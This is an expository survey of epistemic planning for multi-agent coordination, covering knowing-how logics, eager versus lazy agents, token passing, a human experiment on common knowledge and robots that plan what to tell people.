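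Alice does not know whether Bob will say 3, 4, 5 or 6, so she needs a policy rather than a fixed sequence, but she knows that any of these replies would complete the exchange. The result is a limited test of search because the experiment supplied the pattern of five hands and one reply. Even with that pattern, trying the possible announcements one after another took hours for a seven-card puzzle.

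### How the planner scales

The second experiment used larger versions of the letter problem. The agents are nodes in a random network and can pass letters only to their neighbours. As in many social networks, most links are local and a few are long shortcuts. In one version, *MailTell*, whoever receives the letter learns whom it is for, so the planner needs only a sequence that follows the shortest route. In the other, *MailCheck*, an agent who holds the letter can check only whether it is for her, and may pass it on only if it is not. A plan must therefore allow for the letter visiting everyone else before it reaches the right person.

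The figures are averages for 100 trials each.

| MailTell: agents | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the shortest route to the addressee | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Time in seconds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 2.38 | 5.02 |

| MailCheck: agents | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the shortest route through all agents | 10.4 | 16.1 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 33.2 |
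| Time in seconds | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 8.03 | 38.76 |

In MailCheck, every five additional agents multiplied the time by five to nine. This growth comes from the length of the plans, as in ordinary planning, and reasoning about what everyone knows added little to it. The initial state has one world for each possible addressee. The events in each action have mutually exclusive preconditions, so each world can be paired with only one event and no later state has more worlds than the first. Engesser and colleagues estimate that the agents' uncertainty slows the search only in proportion to the number of agents.

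The test problems were favourable in this respect because everyone always knew where the letter was and no action made anyone less certain. *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning* (Engesser and Miller, 2020) proves that if actions can never increase the agents' uncertainty, planning for implicit coordination can be translated into *fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning*, in which the planner always sees the current state but an action may have several outcomes. The question of whether a plan exists is then exactly as hard as in FOND planning, and therefore decidable. The example of Anne's phone call meets this condition.

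### Logics of knowing how

The plan formula names every action, but one often wants to say that an agent knows how to do something, such as get into the flat, without naming the actions. Yanjing Wang proposed a logic for such statements in 2015. Its formula Kh(φ, ψ), where Kh is a single symbol, means that the agent knows how to achieve ψ whenever φ holds. The agent must have one finite sequence of actions that works in every situation where φ is true. The father who visits both post offices in turn has such a sequence, because he will get the present wherever it is. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) determines how hard it is to decide whether a formula of this logic can be true.

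Later versions attach the operator to particular agents and allow strategies that depend on what the agent learns along the way. Kh_i φ then means that agent i has a strategy, made up of her own actions, that she knows she can carry out and knows will terminate with φ true. *Knowing How to Plan* (Li and Wang 2021) uses a logic of this kind for planning. Its nested operators can express that one agent knows how to make another know how to do something.

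In the key story, before Anne phones, these formulas have the following truth values at w:

| Formula | Meaning | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Kh_Bob h | Bob knows how to get the key | false, because at v he would find nothing |
| Kh_Anne h | Anne knows how to make sure that Bob has the key | false, because she is away and can only phone |
| Kh_Anne Kh_Bob h | Anne knows how to make Bob know how to get the key | true, because she can tell him where it is |

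The last formula is true for the same reason that "Anne announces, Bob tries" is an implicitly coordinated plan. It leaves out what each of them does, so it would also be true if Anne needed several steps to let Bob know. The order is fixed, with Anne acting before Bob. If they had to alternate several times, the formula would need another operator for each change of turn.

Li and Wang can also use statements about know-how as goals. Their example is a plan that makes p true and leaves an adversary not knowing how to make it false later. Anne might likewise want Bob, but not a curious neighbour, to know how to get in. She can achieve this by calling Bob privately, but not by shouting "The key is under the mat" across the street, because the neighbour would hear it too and could take the key.

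Given a finite system of states and actions, a computer can check any such formula in polynomial time. Epistemic planning is undecidable in general, but it starts from a different description of the problem. Li and Wang's method starts with a complete list of the states and transitions, whereas an epistemic planner has to compute them, and there may be infinitely many.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, ask what a group knows how to do if its members pool what they know. They combine the approach just described with another tradition, in which a coalition knows how to achieve something if it has a single joint action that works whatever everybody else does. In their logic, a group can use three kinds of action:

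- actions that only the group as a whole can perform, such as moving a heavy couch round a corner
- actions that its members or subgroups can perform by themselves
- independent actions by different members at the same time

The group knows how to achieve φ if it has a strategy made up of such actions and its members' combined knowledge implies that the strategy ends with φ true. The added generality makes formulas harder to check. In *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete*, Wang and de Haan (2026) show that this problem is among the hardest solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems.

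In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a patient has two illnesses, and each of two doctors is sure of only one. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other. Neither doctor knows what to prescribe, but their combined knowledge leaves a single possibility, so as a group they know how to cure both illnesses.

By this definition, Anne and Bob as a group know how to get the key before anyone has phoned, because Anne knows that it is under the mat, Bob can reach it, and their combined knowledge excludes v. But Bob still doesn't know where to look. The formula Kh_Anne Kh_Bob h is more useful to him, since it can be true only if Anne has some way of telling him where the key is.

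## From 2018: agents who settle on different plans, and how a plan itself is made public

After Anne's phone call, only Bob can take the key, so they can hardly disagree about what happens next. But in many tasks several plans would work, and each agent may settle on a different one. This can happen even with implicitly coordinated plans, in which each agent knows at its turn that it can take its action and that the rest of the plan will succeed.

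In *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018) examined what happens when agents work out their policies separately and end up following different ones. Each agent knows that its own policy would reach the goal if everyone followed it. There is no fixed order of turns, so at each step any agent whose own policy gives it an action may act. The agents are certain to succeed if they all have the same policy.

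The policies are *maximal* to keep the analysis simple. A maximal policy covers every state that anyone's actions could lead to and from which the goal can still be reached, so an agent has a planned action even when someone else does something she did not expect.

### Agents who wait for each other

Suppose somebody knocks, and Anne and Bob both want the door open. Either can open it. Anne's policy is that Bob opens the door, and Bob's policy is that Anne does. Each policy would work if both followed it, but if Anne and Bob each follow their own, neither opens the door.

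Bolander and colleagues call this a *deadlock*, a situation in which the goal is unmet and at least one policy prescribes an action, but no agent's policy prescribes an action for that agent. Anne and Bob are *lazy* agents, who leave the work to others whenever a working policy allows it.

*Naively eager* agents instead choose their own actions whenever a working policy allows it. They never reach a deadlock. Suppose that Anne's policy leaves the next step to Bob. Since she knows the policy works, Bob must know at that point that his step is possible and that the rest will succeed. He therefore has a working policy in which he acts, and because he is eager, he chooses such a policy.

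### Agents who undo each other's moves

Eagerness causes a different problem. A chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is to move it to either end. Lisa can only move it left and Ralph can only move it right, one cell at a time.

```
cell 1      cell 2      cell 3      cell 4      cell 5
target                  piece                   target
```

If both are naively eager, Lisa's policy is to move left from every cell and Ralph's is to move right. Lisa moves the piece to cell 2, Ralph moves it back to cell 3, and this can go on forever. They succeed only if one of them gets far enough ahead, for example if Lisa moves twice in a row at the start.

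The obvious remedy is for agents to prefer short plans. Once Lisa has moved the piece to cell 2, finishing the task takes one more step to the left or three to the right. If Ralph chooses the shortest plan, he leaves the last step to her.

### Counting steps from the right point of view

Counting steps becomes harder when agents know different things. Suppose the piece is in cell 3, but Lisa cannot tell whether it is in 3 or 4, and Ralph cannot tell whether it is in 2 or 3. Each counts the steps a plan takes in the worst case.

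| | Worst case for going left | Worst case for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa, who considers cells 3 and 4 possible | 3 | 2 |
| Ralph, who considers cells 2 and 3 possible | 2 | 3 |

Lisa concludes that Ralph should move the piece, and Ralph concludes that Lisa should, so they are in a deadlock again.

Bolander and colleagues solve this by counting each step from the point of view of the agent who takes it. The *perspective-sensitive cost* κ_π(s) of a policy π in a state s is 0 if π prescribes no action in s. Otherwise it is

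κ_π(s) = 1 + max κ_π(s′)

where the maximum covers every action a that π prescribes in s and every state s′ that may result from sʷ⁽ᵃ⁾ ⊗ a. Here ω(a) is the owner of a, so the calculation first shifts to the owner's perspective, then applies the action and takes the worst result.

Lisa owns the moves to the left, so both agents now calculate the cost of going left from her perspective and the cost of going right from Ralph's, and get 3 for each. A policy is *subjectively optimal* if no agent it assigns an action to has a lower-cost policy from her own perspective. *Optimally eager* agents choose among the subjectively optimal policies and prefer those in which they act themselves.

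In the example the costs are equal, so both agents want to start. If Lisa acts first and moves the piece to cell 2, Ralph calculates a cost of 3 for going right and only 2 for going left, so he lets her continue.

Bolander and colleagues prove that optimally eager agents with maximal policies always reach the goal if the task is *uniformly observable*. This means that all agents fail to distinguish exactly the same worlds at the start, and exactly the same events in every action. The proof has two parts:

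1. **Somebody always acts.** Suppose that Anne's policy waits for Bob. Bob's best policy then costs no more than Anne's, because hers already takes his perspective into account. If Bob waits for Carol, her best policy costs no more than his, and so on. If the chain came back to Anne, acting herself would cost her no more than waiting, and as an eager agent she would have chosen to act. The chain therefore ends with somebody who acts.
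2. **The process ends.** Each action lowers the remaining cost for the agent who performs it by at least 1. Since everybody has the same information, they all agree on the remaining cost, which must eventually reach 0.

The argument in the first part does not depend on uniform observability, so optimally eager agents never reach a deadlock in any task. Lazy agents who choose optimal policies can still reach one, because opening the door takes one step whether Anne or Bob does it.

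### When each agent knows a different target

In another version, both agents can see the piece in cell 3. Lisa knows that cell 1 is a target but not whether cell 5 is, and Ralph knows that cell 5 is a target but not whether cell 1 is. It is common knowledge that there is at least one target.

```
x: only cell 1  -- Lisa --  y: both cells  -- Ralph --  z: only cell 5
                            (actual)
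```

The goal formula in the 2018 paper is (t₁ → at₁) ∧ (t₅ → at₅), where t₁ means that cell 1 is a target and at₁ means that the piece is there. This does not fit the story, because both cells are targets at y, so the piece would have to be in two cells at once and no plan could succeed. In the tutorial, Bolander and colleagues describe the same problem with a lever, which Lisa and Ralph only have to pull to one of the goal positions. *Token-based Execution Semantics for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula of the right form for the lever. For the chess piece it becomes (t₁ ∧ at₁) ∨ (t₅ ∧ at₅), meaning that the piece is in a target cell.

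The task is solvable with this goal, since two moves in either direction are enough. However, Lisa considers x possible, where only cell 1 satisfies the goal. Any policy that she knows will work therefore has her move left, and any policy that Ralph knows will work has him move right. They can push the piece back and forth forever, even though every move belongs to a plan that the agent making it knows will work.

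Preferring some policies over others cannot help, because neither agent has a choice. Bolander and colleagues conclude that for any group of two or more agents, however they choose their policies, there is a solvable task in which they may fail.

Lisa and Ralph can solve the problem with two announcements before anyone moves. Lisa says, "Cell 1 is a target," and Ralph says, "Cell 5 is a target."

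```
at the start:              x  -- Lisa --  y  -- Ralph --  z
after Lisa's statement:    x  -- Lisa --  y
after Ralph's statement:                  y
```

Only one world remains and everyone can see every move, so the task is now uniformly observable and the success theorem applies. Going left and going right both have cost 2. Whoever moves first lowers the cost of her own direction, and the other agent lets her finish.

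Lisa's announcement alone would not be enough. Ralph would then know about both targets, but Lisa still could not rule out x and would have to go left whatever he did. If Ralph went first and moved the piece to cell 4, she would move it back to cell 3, and they could repeat this indefinitely.

A planner that looks for the policy with the fewest steps would leave out these announcements, because Lisa already knows a plan with two steps and speaking first would add a third. In the story of the key, Anne's planner includes the phone call because no plan works without it. Here each agent has a plan that seems complete from her own point of view, so somebody has to require the announcements before planning starts.

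### Two robots at a junction

Announcements can also be part of the plan. In another example from Bolander and colleagues, two robots share four cells, each with room for only one robot.

```
cell 1 ---- cell 2 ---- cell 3
              |
            cell 4
```

The square robot has to get from cell 1 to cell 3, and the circular robot from cell 3 to cell 2. If both targets are common knowledge, five moves are enough. The circular robot goes through cell 2 to cell 4, the square one drives past it to cell 3, and the circular one returns to cell 2.

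Now suppose that each robot knows only its own target for certain. As far as the other robot knows, the square one may be heading for cell 3 or 4, and the circular one for cell 1 or 2. If the circular robot waits in cell 4, it may be standing on the square robot's target. Bolander and colleagues give this policy instead:

| Step | Moves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The square robot goes from 1 through 2 to 4 | 2 | It lets the circular robot reach cell 1 |
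| The circular robot goes from 3 through 2 to 1 | 2 | From there it blocks neither of the square robot's possible targets |
| The square robot goes from 4 through 2 to 3 and announces that it has arrived | 2 | It knows its own target |
| The circular robot goes from 1 to 2 | 1 | It now knows that it will not be in the way |

This takes seven moves instead of five, not counting announcements. The square robot can make the announcement just by visibly powering down. Without this announcement, the circular robot could not tell whether the square one had reached its target in cell 3 or was still on its way to cell 4. If the square robot was still on its way, the circular one might block it by moving to cell 2.

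The task is not uniformly observable, so the success theorem does not cover it, but the policy succeeds from this starting position whichever subjectively optimal policy the circular robot has chosen. If the robots could announce their targets at the start, they would not need the detour, and the five-move plan would be enough.

### Announcing the plan itself

Lisa could avoid the problem by saying, "Let's move it left." If Ralph agrees, they have a common policy, and if that policy works, they are certain to succeed. But the basic logic of public announcements cannot represent her sentence, because its worlds do not record what anyone is going to do.

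The nearest available formula is ((left)) ((left)) γ, which means that two moves to the left are possible and lead to the goal γ. If both targets are common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that two moves to the left would work and that two moves to the right would work. Announcing either fact therefore removes no worlds, and the agents are still undecided.

Logicians have extended the models in several ways so that a plan can be a fact about the present. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Eric Pacuit, 2009) does so by adding *protocols*. A protocol is a set of permitted sequences of events, including every initial part of each sequence. Each world can have its own protocol, and an event can happen at a world only if its precondition is true there and that world's protocol permits it.

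Suppose that a supervisor has decided which way the piece will go, but has not yet told Lisa and Ralph.

```
permitted: left, left  -- Lisa, Ralph --  permitted: right, right
(actual)
```

If the supervisor says, "It goes left," this removes the second world, and it becomes common knowledge that only moves to the left may follow. The supervisor's statement is itself an event, so the protocol in the first world must also permit it.

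Protocols change the laws of public announcement. Let ⊤ be a tautology, so that ⟨φ⟩⊤ means that φ can be announced now. In Plaza's logic this is true whenever φ is true. With protocols, φ may be true while nobody is permitted to announce it. The reduction axiom for knowledge, which calculates what an agent will know from what she knows already, becomes

⟨φ⟩K_i ψ ↔ (⟨φ⟩⊤ ∧ K_i(⟨φ⟩⊤ → ⟨φ⟩ψ))

Agent i therefore learns ψ from φ if she knows that ψ would hold after φ whenever φ can be announced. There may be worlds where φ is true but no one can announce it. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anne will tell Bob where the key is only if the alarm is off. When she says, "The key is under the mat," he also learns that the alarm is off. Her sentence does not imply this, but under the protocol she could not have said it if the alarm were on.

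In this framework the protocols are given from the start, but people often change their plans or misjudge those of others. In 2011 Yanjing Wang developed logics for what agents know when a protocol changes, including when someone announces a new one. *Hidden Protocols*, which Wang published with Hans van Ditmarsch, Sujata Ghosh and Rineke Verbrugge in 2014, deals with agents who are unsure which protocol is in force. In its models, each world comes with the observations that the agents expect there, and an observation removes the worlds where they would not have expected it.

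Unlike protocols, which only limit what may happen, theories of *intention* represent agents' decisions. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a theory in which an agent with an intention stays committed to a goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that it is impossible. In 2009 Yoav Shoham suggested treating intentions as entries in a database, each consisting of an action and a time. An agent who intends an action believes that its effects will follow. She cannot intend an action if she believes its preconditions will be false, and if she comes to believe this later, she must drop the intention and any beliefs that depended on it.

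If worlds also include agents' intentions, "I intend to move the piece left twice" is true or false when Lisa says it. Announcing it removes the worlds where she doesn't intend this, so Ralph can take her moves into account in his own plan. He then relies on her to make those moves, but knowing what she intends now doesn't guarantee that she will.

### Moves that inform

Once it is common knowledge how agents choose their actions, an ordinary move can replace an announcement. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues raise this possibility at the end of their discussion of the chess piece in a 2016 workshop paper, an earlier version of *Better Eager Than Lazy?*.

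Suppose Lisa moves the piece from cell 3 to cell 2. Ralph can reason that Lisa knows whether cell 1 is a target. If cell 1 were not a target, cell 5 would have to be one, and she would not have moved the piece away from it. So cell 1 is a target. Her move has removed world z, just as the sentence "Cell 1 is a target" would have. One more step to the left will now finish the task, while going right would take three, so Ralph leaves that step to her.

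The policies in the 2018 paper cannot use this inference because they depend only on the current state, which does not include how the piece got there. Bolander and colleagues also suggest letting the robots wait deliberately. If the square robot stayed in cell 4, this would show that it had arrived, and if it moved up again, that its target was cell 3. The robots would then need no announcements.

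In *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel works out a case that agents can solve only by *forward induction*, the game-theory term for drawing conclusions from a player's choice of move.

```
cell 1 ---- cell 2 ---- cell 3 ---- cell 4 ---- cell 5
            square        |        circular
                        cell 6
```

The square robot's target is cell 4, but the circular robot knows only that it is cell 1 or 4. The circular robot's target is cell 2, but the square robot knows only that it is cell 2 or 5. If the square robot moves out of the way to cell 6, the circular robot can drive to cell 2. But the circular robot would then block the way to cell 1, which it thinks might be the square robot's target. No implicitly coordinated plan exists, because the circular robot cannot be sure that the square robot will still be able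 to reach its target.

However, if the square robot's target had been cell 1, it would have gone straight there and announced its arrival, because that plan would have been shorter. Its move to cell 6 therefore shows that its target is cell 4. The circular robot can safely drive to cell 2, and the square one then goes to cell 4.

Nebel turns this into a general rule. For each destination a robot may have, the others compare the shortest plan that begins with the observed moves with the shortest plan that does not. They rule out the destination if the second plan is shorter. Everyone sees the moves and can make the same comparison, so the conclusion becomes common knowledge.

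The rule has two limitations. First, a robot that starts in cell 6 could give the same signal only by doing nothing, which the others cannot observe when there is no fixed order of turns. Nebel therefore considers adding a visible "wait" action, or letting the robot move away and come back. Second, a signal works only if the others recognise it as one, so all the robots have to reason equally deeply. A robot that did not recognise the move to cell 6 as a signal would see no safe plan.

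Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, use probabilities instead of certainty. In their main example, three robots that cannot communicate must split up between two tasks, one of which needs two robots. Each robot assigns a probability to every valid division and updates these probabilities by watching how far the others are from each task or which way they are heading. It also estimates what the others will conclude from watching it, so it prefers movements that make its own choice clear.

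In simulations, robots that took the others' perspectives did better than robots that reasoned only from their own observations and robots that chose tasks greedily. This is evidence that movement can partly replace an announcement, but the robots end up with shared estimates rather than common knowledge.

### What it costs not to publish a plan

In *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (2019), Nebel, Bolander and colleagues studied the robots' problem for any number of agents on any network of places. The agents move one at a time to a free neighbouring place and plan again whenever one of them does something unexpected.

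If all destinations are common knowledge, optimally eager agents always succeed. But finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, and they may have to do it again after every move. *Conservative* agents avoid this by accepting longer plans. When they replan, they treat all the moves made so far as the beginning of the new plan, and no plan may return to an earlier arrangement of the agents. Eager conservative agents also always succeed, but they may take a very long time.

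Suppose that n agents each stand one step from their destination, and none is in another's way. They could all arrive in n moves. But an eager agent always plans to move next itself, and if it has already arrived, it can only step back. In the worst case the group goes through all 2ⁿ arrangements, so nine agents could need 511 moves instead of nine. Nebel and colleagues point out that agents who cannot publish a common plan have to accept one of these drawbacks.

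If each agent knows only its own destination, arrival announcements become essential, and an agent that has made one may not move again. Plans then depend on *stepping stones*, arrangements in which one agent can reach every destination it might have without anyone else moving, and the others can still reach theirs whichever destination it turns out to have. The circular robot creates one for the square robot when it goes to cell 1. Nebel and colleagues prove that any working plan can be simplified so that it branches only at stepping stones, so if a plan exists, there is one whose length grows at most with the fourth power of the number of places.

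An arrival announcement can also help agents who could not find a plan at first. Suppose a third robot stands in the row from Nebel's example, and some combinations of destinations for the other two would be impossible to achieve. The third robot then cannot find a plan. If the square robot knows that its destination is cell 1, it can go there and announce its arrival. The announcement leaves fewer possibilities, so the others can work out the rest of the plan.

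Even in this special setting, optimally eager agents may keep moving forever without reaching their goal. Conservative eager agents always succeed, but may again need exponentially many moves. Planning is also harder when the destinations are not common knowledge, because deciding whether there is a plan of at most a given length is then PSPACE-complete instead of NP-complete. For a fixed number of agents, however, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

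### Passing a token

In Engesser and colleagues' token paper, a change to the rules of the task, not to what the agents know, keeps Lisa and Ralph from interfering with each other. Only the agent who holds the single token may act. At the start, any agent may take it, and the holder may later pass it to anyone else. Who has the token is always common knowledge.

In the chess example, whoever takes the token first moves the piece to the target she knows about, and neither agent needs to learn about the other's target. Engesser and colleagues prove that with a token, agents who follow maximal and subjectively optimal policies always stop eventually, even if the task is not uniformly observable. The holder's remaining cost falls by at least 1 with each action. When she passes the token on, the new holder's best policy costs no more than the previous holder had calculated, because her calculation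 already took the new holder's perspective into account.

This proof works only if passing the token counts as a step. Otherwise, agents could pass it around forever without adding to the number of steps counted in their plans.

The token also makes some solvable tasks unsolvable. Suppose Anne has a parcel for either Bob or Carol, but does not know which of them it is for. Without a token, she can put it on the table, and the right person will take it. With a token, she also has to pass the token to the right person, and she does not know who that is. A policy still works with a token if, after each action, the agent who performed it can name someone who will be able to act next. Engesser and colleagues report that the solutions to most tasks in the literature meet this condition, including those for path finding with unknown destinations.

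Agents who make a new plan after every step, instead of following a maximal policy, can still get stuck. In an example from the token paper, two players on opposite sides of a building want to get a ball onto the roof, and each can see only her own side. The player on the left kicks it, and it lands either on the roof or on the other side. The player on the right never misses the roof.

Suppose the left player's first kick lands on the roof. She cannot see this, so she passes the token across in case the ball has gone over. The right player sees no ball and thinks it may still be on the left, so she passes the token back. They have reached their goal, but neither knows it, and the token goes back and forth forever.

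Engesser and colleagues prevent this by adding hᵢ → K_i γ to the goal γ for each agent i, where hᵢ means that agent i holds the token. Whoever holds the token at the end must then know that the task is complete. Optimally eager agents with this stronger goal always stop, even if they plan again after every step. If the left player can also throw the ball safely to the other side, with this goal she does that instead of kicking it. The right player then kicks it onto the roof and knows that they have finished.

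## From 2020: robots that decide what to tell people

The agents in all these plans draw every conclusion that their information supports. A robot that shares a task with a person has to predict what the person will conclude, and people may reason less thoroughly. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 participants play a game they call the Canteen Dilemma to measure how people reason about each other's knowledge.

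### Coffee before nine

Two colleagues arrive at work by bus between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each sees only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and the office without contacting the other. They would like to have coffee together, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. Meeting in the canteen before 9:00 is the best outcome, and both going to the office is slightly worse. Splitting up is much worse, and so is going to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

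Suppose you arrive at 8:30 and your colleague at 8:40. This game has the same structure as the number puzzle in which Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one:

```
you 8:30, she 8:40  -- she --  you 8:50, she 8:40  -- you --  you 8:50, she 9:00
(actual)
```

You both know that there is time for coffee, but she does not know that you know it. For all she knows, you arrived at 8:50 and could not rule out that she arrived at 9:00. Each ten minutes earlier that you arrive adds one level to what you know about her knowledge. But a chain of such possibilities always leads to 9:00, so it is never common knowledge that there is time.

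The players can be sure of not splitting up only if both always go to the office. If you go to the canteen when you arrive at a certain time before 9:00, your colleague must also go there when she arrives ten minutes later, since you might be waiting for her. You must then go there when you arrive ten minutes after that, and so on until one of you goes to the canteen after 9:00.

Of the participants, 680 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and played up to ten rounds. The other 122 were students on two artificial intelligence courses, who played up to 30 rounds without pay. The online players started with a bonus of $10 and lost part of it in every round. A single split could cost a player as much as $9.21, depending on how certain she had said she was. Two players who always chose the office and said they were very certain would have kept $9.80.

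The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs had any money left after ten rounds. In all three groups, players who arrived at 8:50 chose the canteen about half the time. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 chose it, and earlier arrivals almost always did. Almost half the pairs with one player arriving at 8:50 split up. Experience did not help much. After a split, the online players went to the canteen a little less often, but pairs then split up at earlier arrival times.

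Bolander and colleagues suggest that players may be unable to repeat the argument often enough, or that they may understand it but doubt that their colleague does. Answers to a later question support the first explanation. The researchers asked which arrival time would be safe for the canteen if the players could agree on one beforehand. An agreement would remove the doubt about the colleague, yet about three quarters of the answers lay between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% were "There is no such time". They also asked whether it would be common knowledge, after a player arrived at 8:10, that both had arrived before 9:00, and 89% said yes. This is weaker evidence, since some players may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

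So people distinguished between knowing and not knowing that there was time, but treated a few levels of shared knowledge as if they were common knowledge. A robot that expected people to reason perfectly would predict their choices badly. If it followed the only safe rule and went to the office at 8:20, it would almost always be alone there, because the rule is safe only if the partner follows it too.

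The result is less of a problem for implicitly coordinated plans, in which agents take turns and need only one level of knowledge for each action. By about age seven, children can usually reason about what one person thinks another believes. Earlier experiments that Bolander and colleagues review found that people act differently after a public announcement than after private messages, even when those messages describe what others know. People therefore seem to recognise common knowledge when someone creates it openly, but they also see it where it does not exist.

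### The missing glasses

In 2021 Bolander and colleagues built a planner for implicit coordination into Pepper, a humanoid robot. In their motivating example, a woman asks a robot to help her find her glasses. The robot plans to find them and then announce where they are. If she finds them first, a robot that cannot take her perspective may still announce that the glasses are in her hands.

In the formal version, the glasses are in one of two boxes, and neither the woman nor the robot knows which. The goal is for it to be common knowledge that she knows where they are. Either of them can look into a box while the other watches without seeing what is inside. If the robot looks into box 1, it still has to tell her where the glasses are. If she looks into box 1 herself, the goal is met at once and the robot has nothing left to do, even though it does not know what she saw. The goal requires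 common knowledge because an agent might otherwise keep acting after another had finished the task.

The planner looks for a policy as follows:

1. For each state, it takes the perspective of each agent in turn and tries every action that the agent knows to be possible. One action that leads to the goal is enough.
2. After an action, it considers every world that the acting agent cannot rule out. The policy must reach the goal from all of them.
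3. When it finds a state where the goal is true, it marks that state as solved and works backwards to the states that led there.
4. Once the initial state is solved, it extracts the policy with the fewest steps in the worst case.

The planner also merges worlds at which exactly the same formulas are true. It does this in a fixed order, so two states that look the same to an agent always produce the same model. The policy then prescribes the same action in both, which the 2017 definition did not guarantee.

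The researchers compared this planner with that of Engesser and colleagues on path-finding problems with unknown destinations. On the largest problem that both solved, the new planner was about 19 times as fast, and without the merging step it was about 43 times as fast. The older planner did not solve the three largest problems within 48 hours. Merging only slowed the new planner here because each action had a single possible event and produced no duplicate worlds. It was essential in a second test, where two agents take turns flipping a coin that only the flipper sees. Merging keeps the number of worlds there to at most two, instead of letting it double with every flip.

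In one of the robot's scenarios, four closed boxes contain four cubes. The robot can reach two of the boxes and a person can reach the other two, and each is looking for a particular cube. The robot looks into its own boxes and announces where the person's cube is if it finds it, but says nothing about the other cubes. In the other scenario, the robot and a person have to get past each other on a grid marked on the floor. Each knows only their own destination, and they cannot speak.

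Cameras let the robot recognise faces, body postures and markers on the objects. Its program translates each detected movement into an action, computes the product update and deletes the outcomes that contradict what the cameras recorded. The robot then acts if its policy gives it an action, waits if it is the person's turn, and otherwise makes a new plan. Only one of them may move at a time, so green lights on the robot show when the person can go.

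Bolander and colleagues report running times and demonstrations, but no measurements of how people responded to the robot. Their models also represent only what people know, so the planner cannot represent a person who is sure that her glasses are in one box when they are in another.

### Telling or fetching

A robot that knows where something is can often help without speaking. Bolander (2021), in *Theory of Mind and Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gives an example in which a cube is in box 1. The robot knows this, but the person thinks that it may be in box 1 or box 2. The goal is for the person to hold the cube. Let each movement cost 1 and each announcement cost c:

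| Plan | Cost | Implicitly coordinated? |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes the cube from box 1 | 1 | no, because she does not know that it is there |
| The robot takes the cube and hands it to her | 2 | yes |
| The robot says that the cube is in box 1, and she takes it | 1 + c | yes |

The last two plans both have two steps, so a planner that only counts steps ranks them equally. Bolander points out that if speaking has a lower cost than moving things, telling her is the only optimal solution. By the same calculation, the robot should fetch the cube if c is greater than 1, for example because she is on the phone. The logic determines which plans will work, and the robot chooses among them using costs set by its designer.

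Bolander also describes a demonstration in which the robot's reply depends on what each person has seen. He and his colleague Lasse are with the robot, and Lasse leaves the room. Bolander then says he wants two cubes in the same box, and the robot does nothing. When Lasse comes back and says the same, the robot answers, "It is already true."

### Correcting only the beliefs that affect the task

*Human-aware planning* predicts what a person will do in a shared task and plans the robot's actions around it. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) describes a planner that keeps a separate list of the person's beliefs, some of which may be false. The planner updates this list with the effects of her actions, the robot's actions that she watches, what she can see when she enters a room and what the robot tells her.

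Suppose a person and a robot are cooking pasta. While she fetches the pasta from another room, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted. The pasta must go in after the salt, so she could wait forever for the robot to salt the water.

The planner counts a difference in beliefs as *relevant* if it changes which actions the person thinks she can take, or what effects an action would have. It then searches for the fewest facts the robot can tell her to make the remaining differences irrelevant. In the example, the robot mentions the salt but not the stove.

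The researchers tested the planner on the pasta task and a box-packing task, using 512 starting situations. The person's beliefs were partly wrong in 448 of these. The planner always found a valid plan, and about 62% of its plans included a message. In the others, the person could see whatever she needed to know. An older version, which assumed that people always notice what the robot does, succeeded in 21.8% of the cases where beliefs differed at the start.

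The people were simulated, and they noticed exactly what the planner's rules specified. The researchers also admit that the rule for speaking is short-sighted. The robot corrects every relevant false belief without working out whether the mistake would do any harm. The simulated person also can't be unsure of anything, since she is always convinced of what is on her list.

Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) add this uncertainty with epistemic models in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*. In their example, a red cube is on the main table and a white one is on another. There are two opaque boxes, and cubes from different tables must go into different boxes, but it does not matter which. While the person fetches the white cube, the robot puts the red one into box 1.

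```
while she is away:              box 1 -- box 2 -- robot's hand -- still on the table
when she has looked around:     box 1 -- box 2
after "Box 2 is empty":         box 1
```

Each row lists the places where she thinks the red cube may be. The robot can tell her that box 2 is empty, or wait until she asks. If the main table also has a yellow cube, the robot can instead hold on to that cube until she returns and then put it into box 1 in front of her. Since both cubes came from the main table, she can infer that the red one is in box 1 too. The action replaces an announcement, as Lisa's move of the chess piece did.

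The planner needed messages only when the boxes were opaque:

| Cubes | Most actions the robot can take while she is away | Boxes | Message needed? | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | transparent | no | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | opaque | yes | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | transparent | no | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | opaque | yes | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | transparent | no | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 4 | opaque | yes | 3.5 hours |

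The time grows so quickly because the person has to consider every sequence of actions the robot might have taken while she was away. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for short, face-to-face tasks. They call their experiments preliminary, and they were still evaluating the planner with users.

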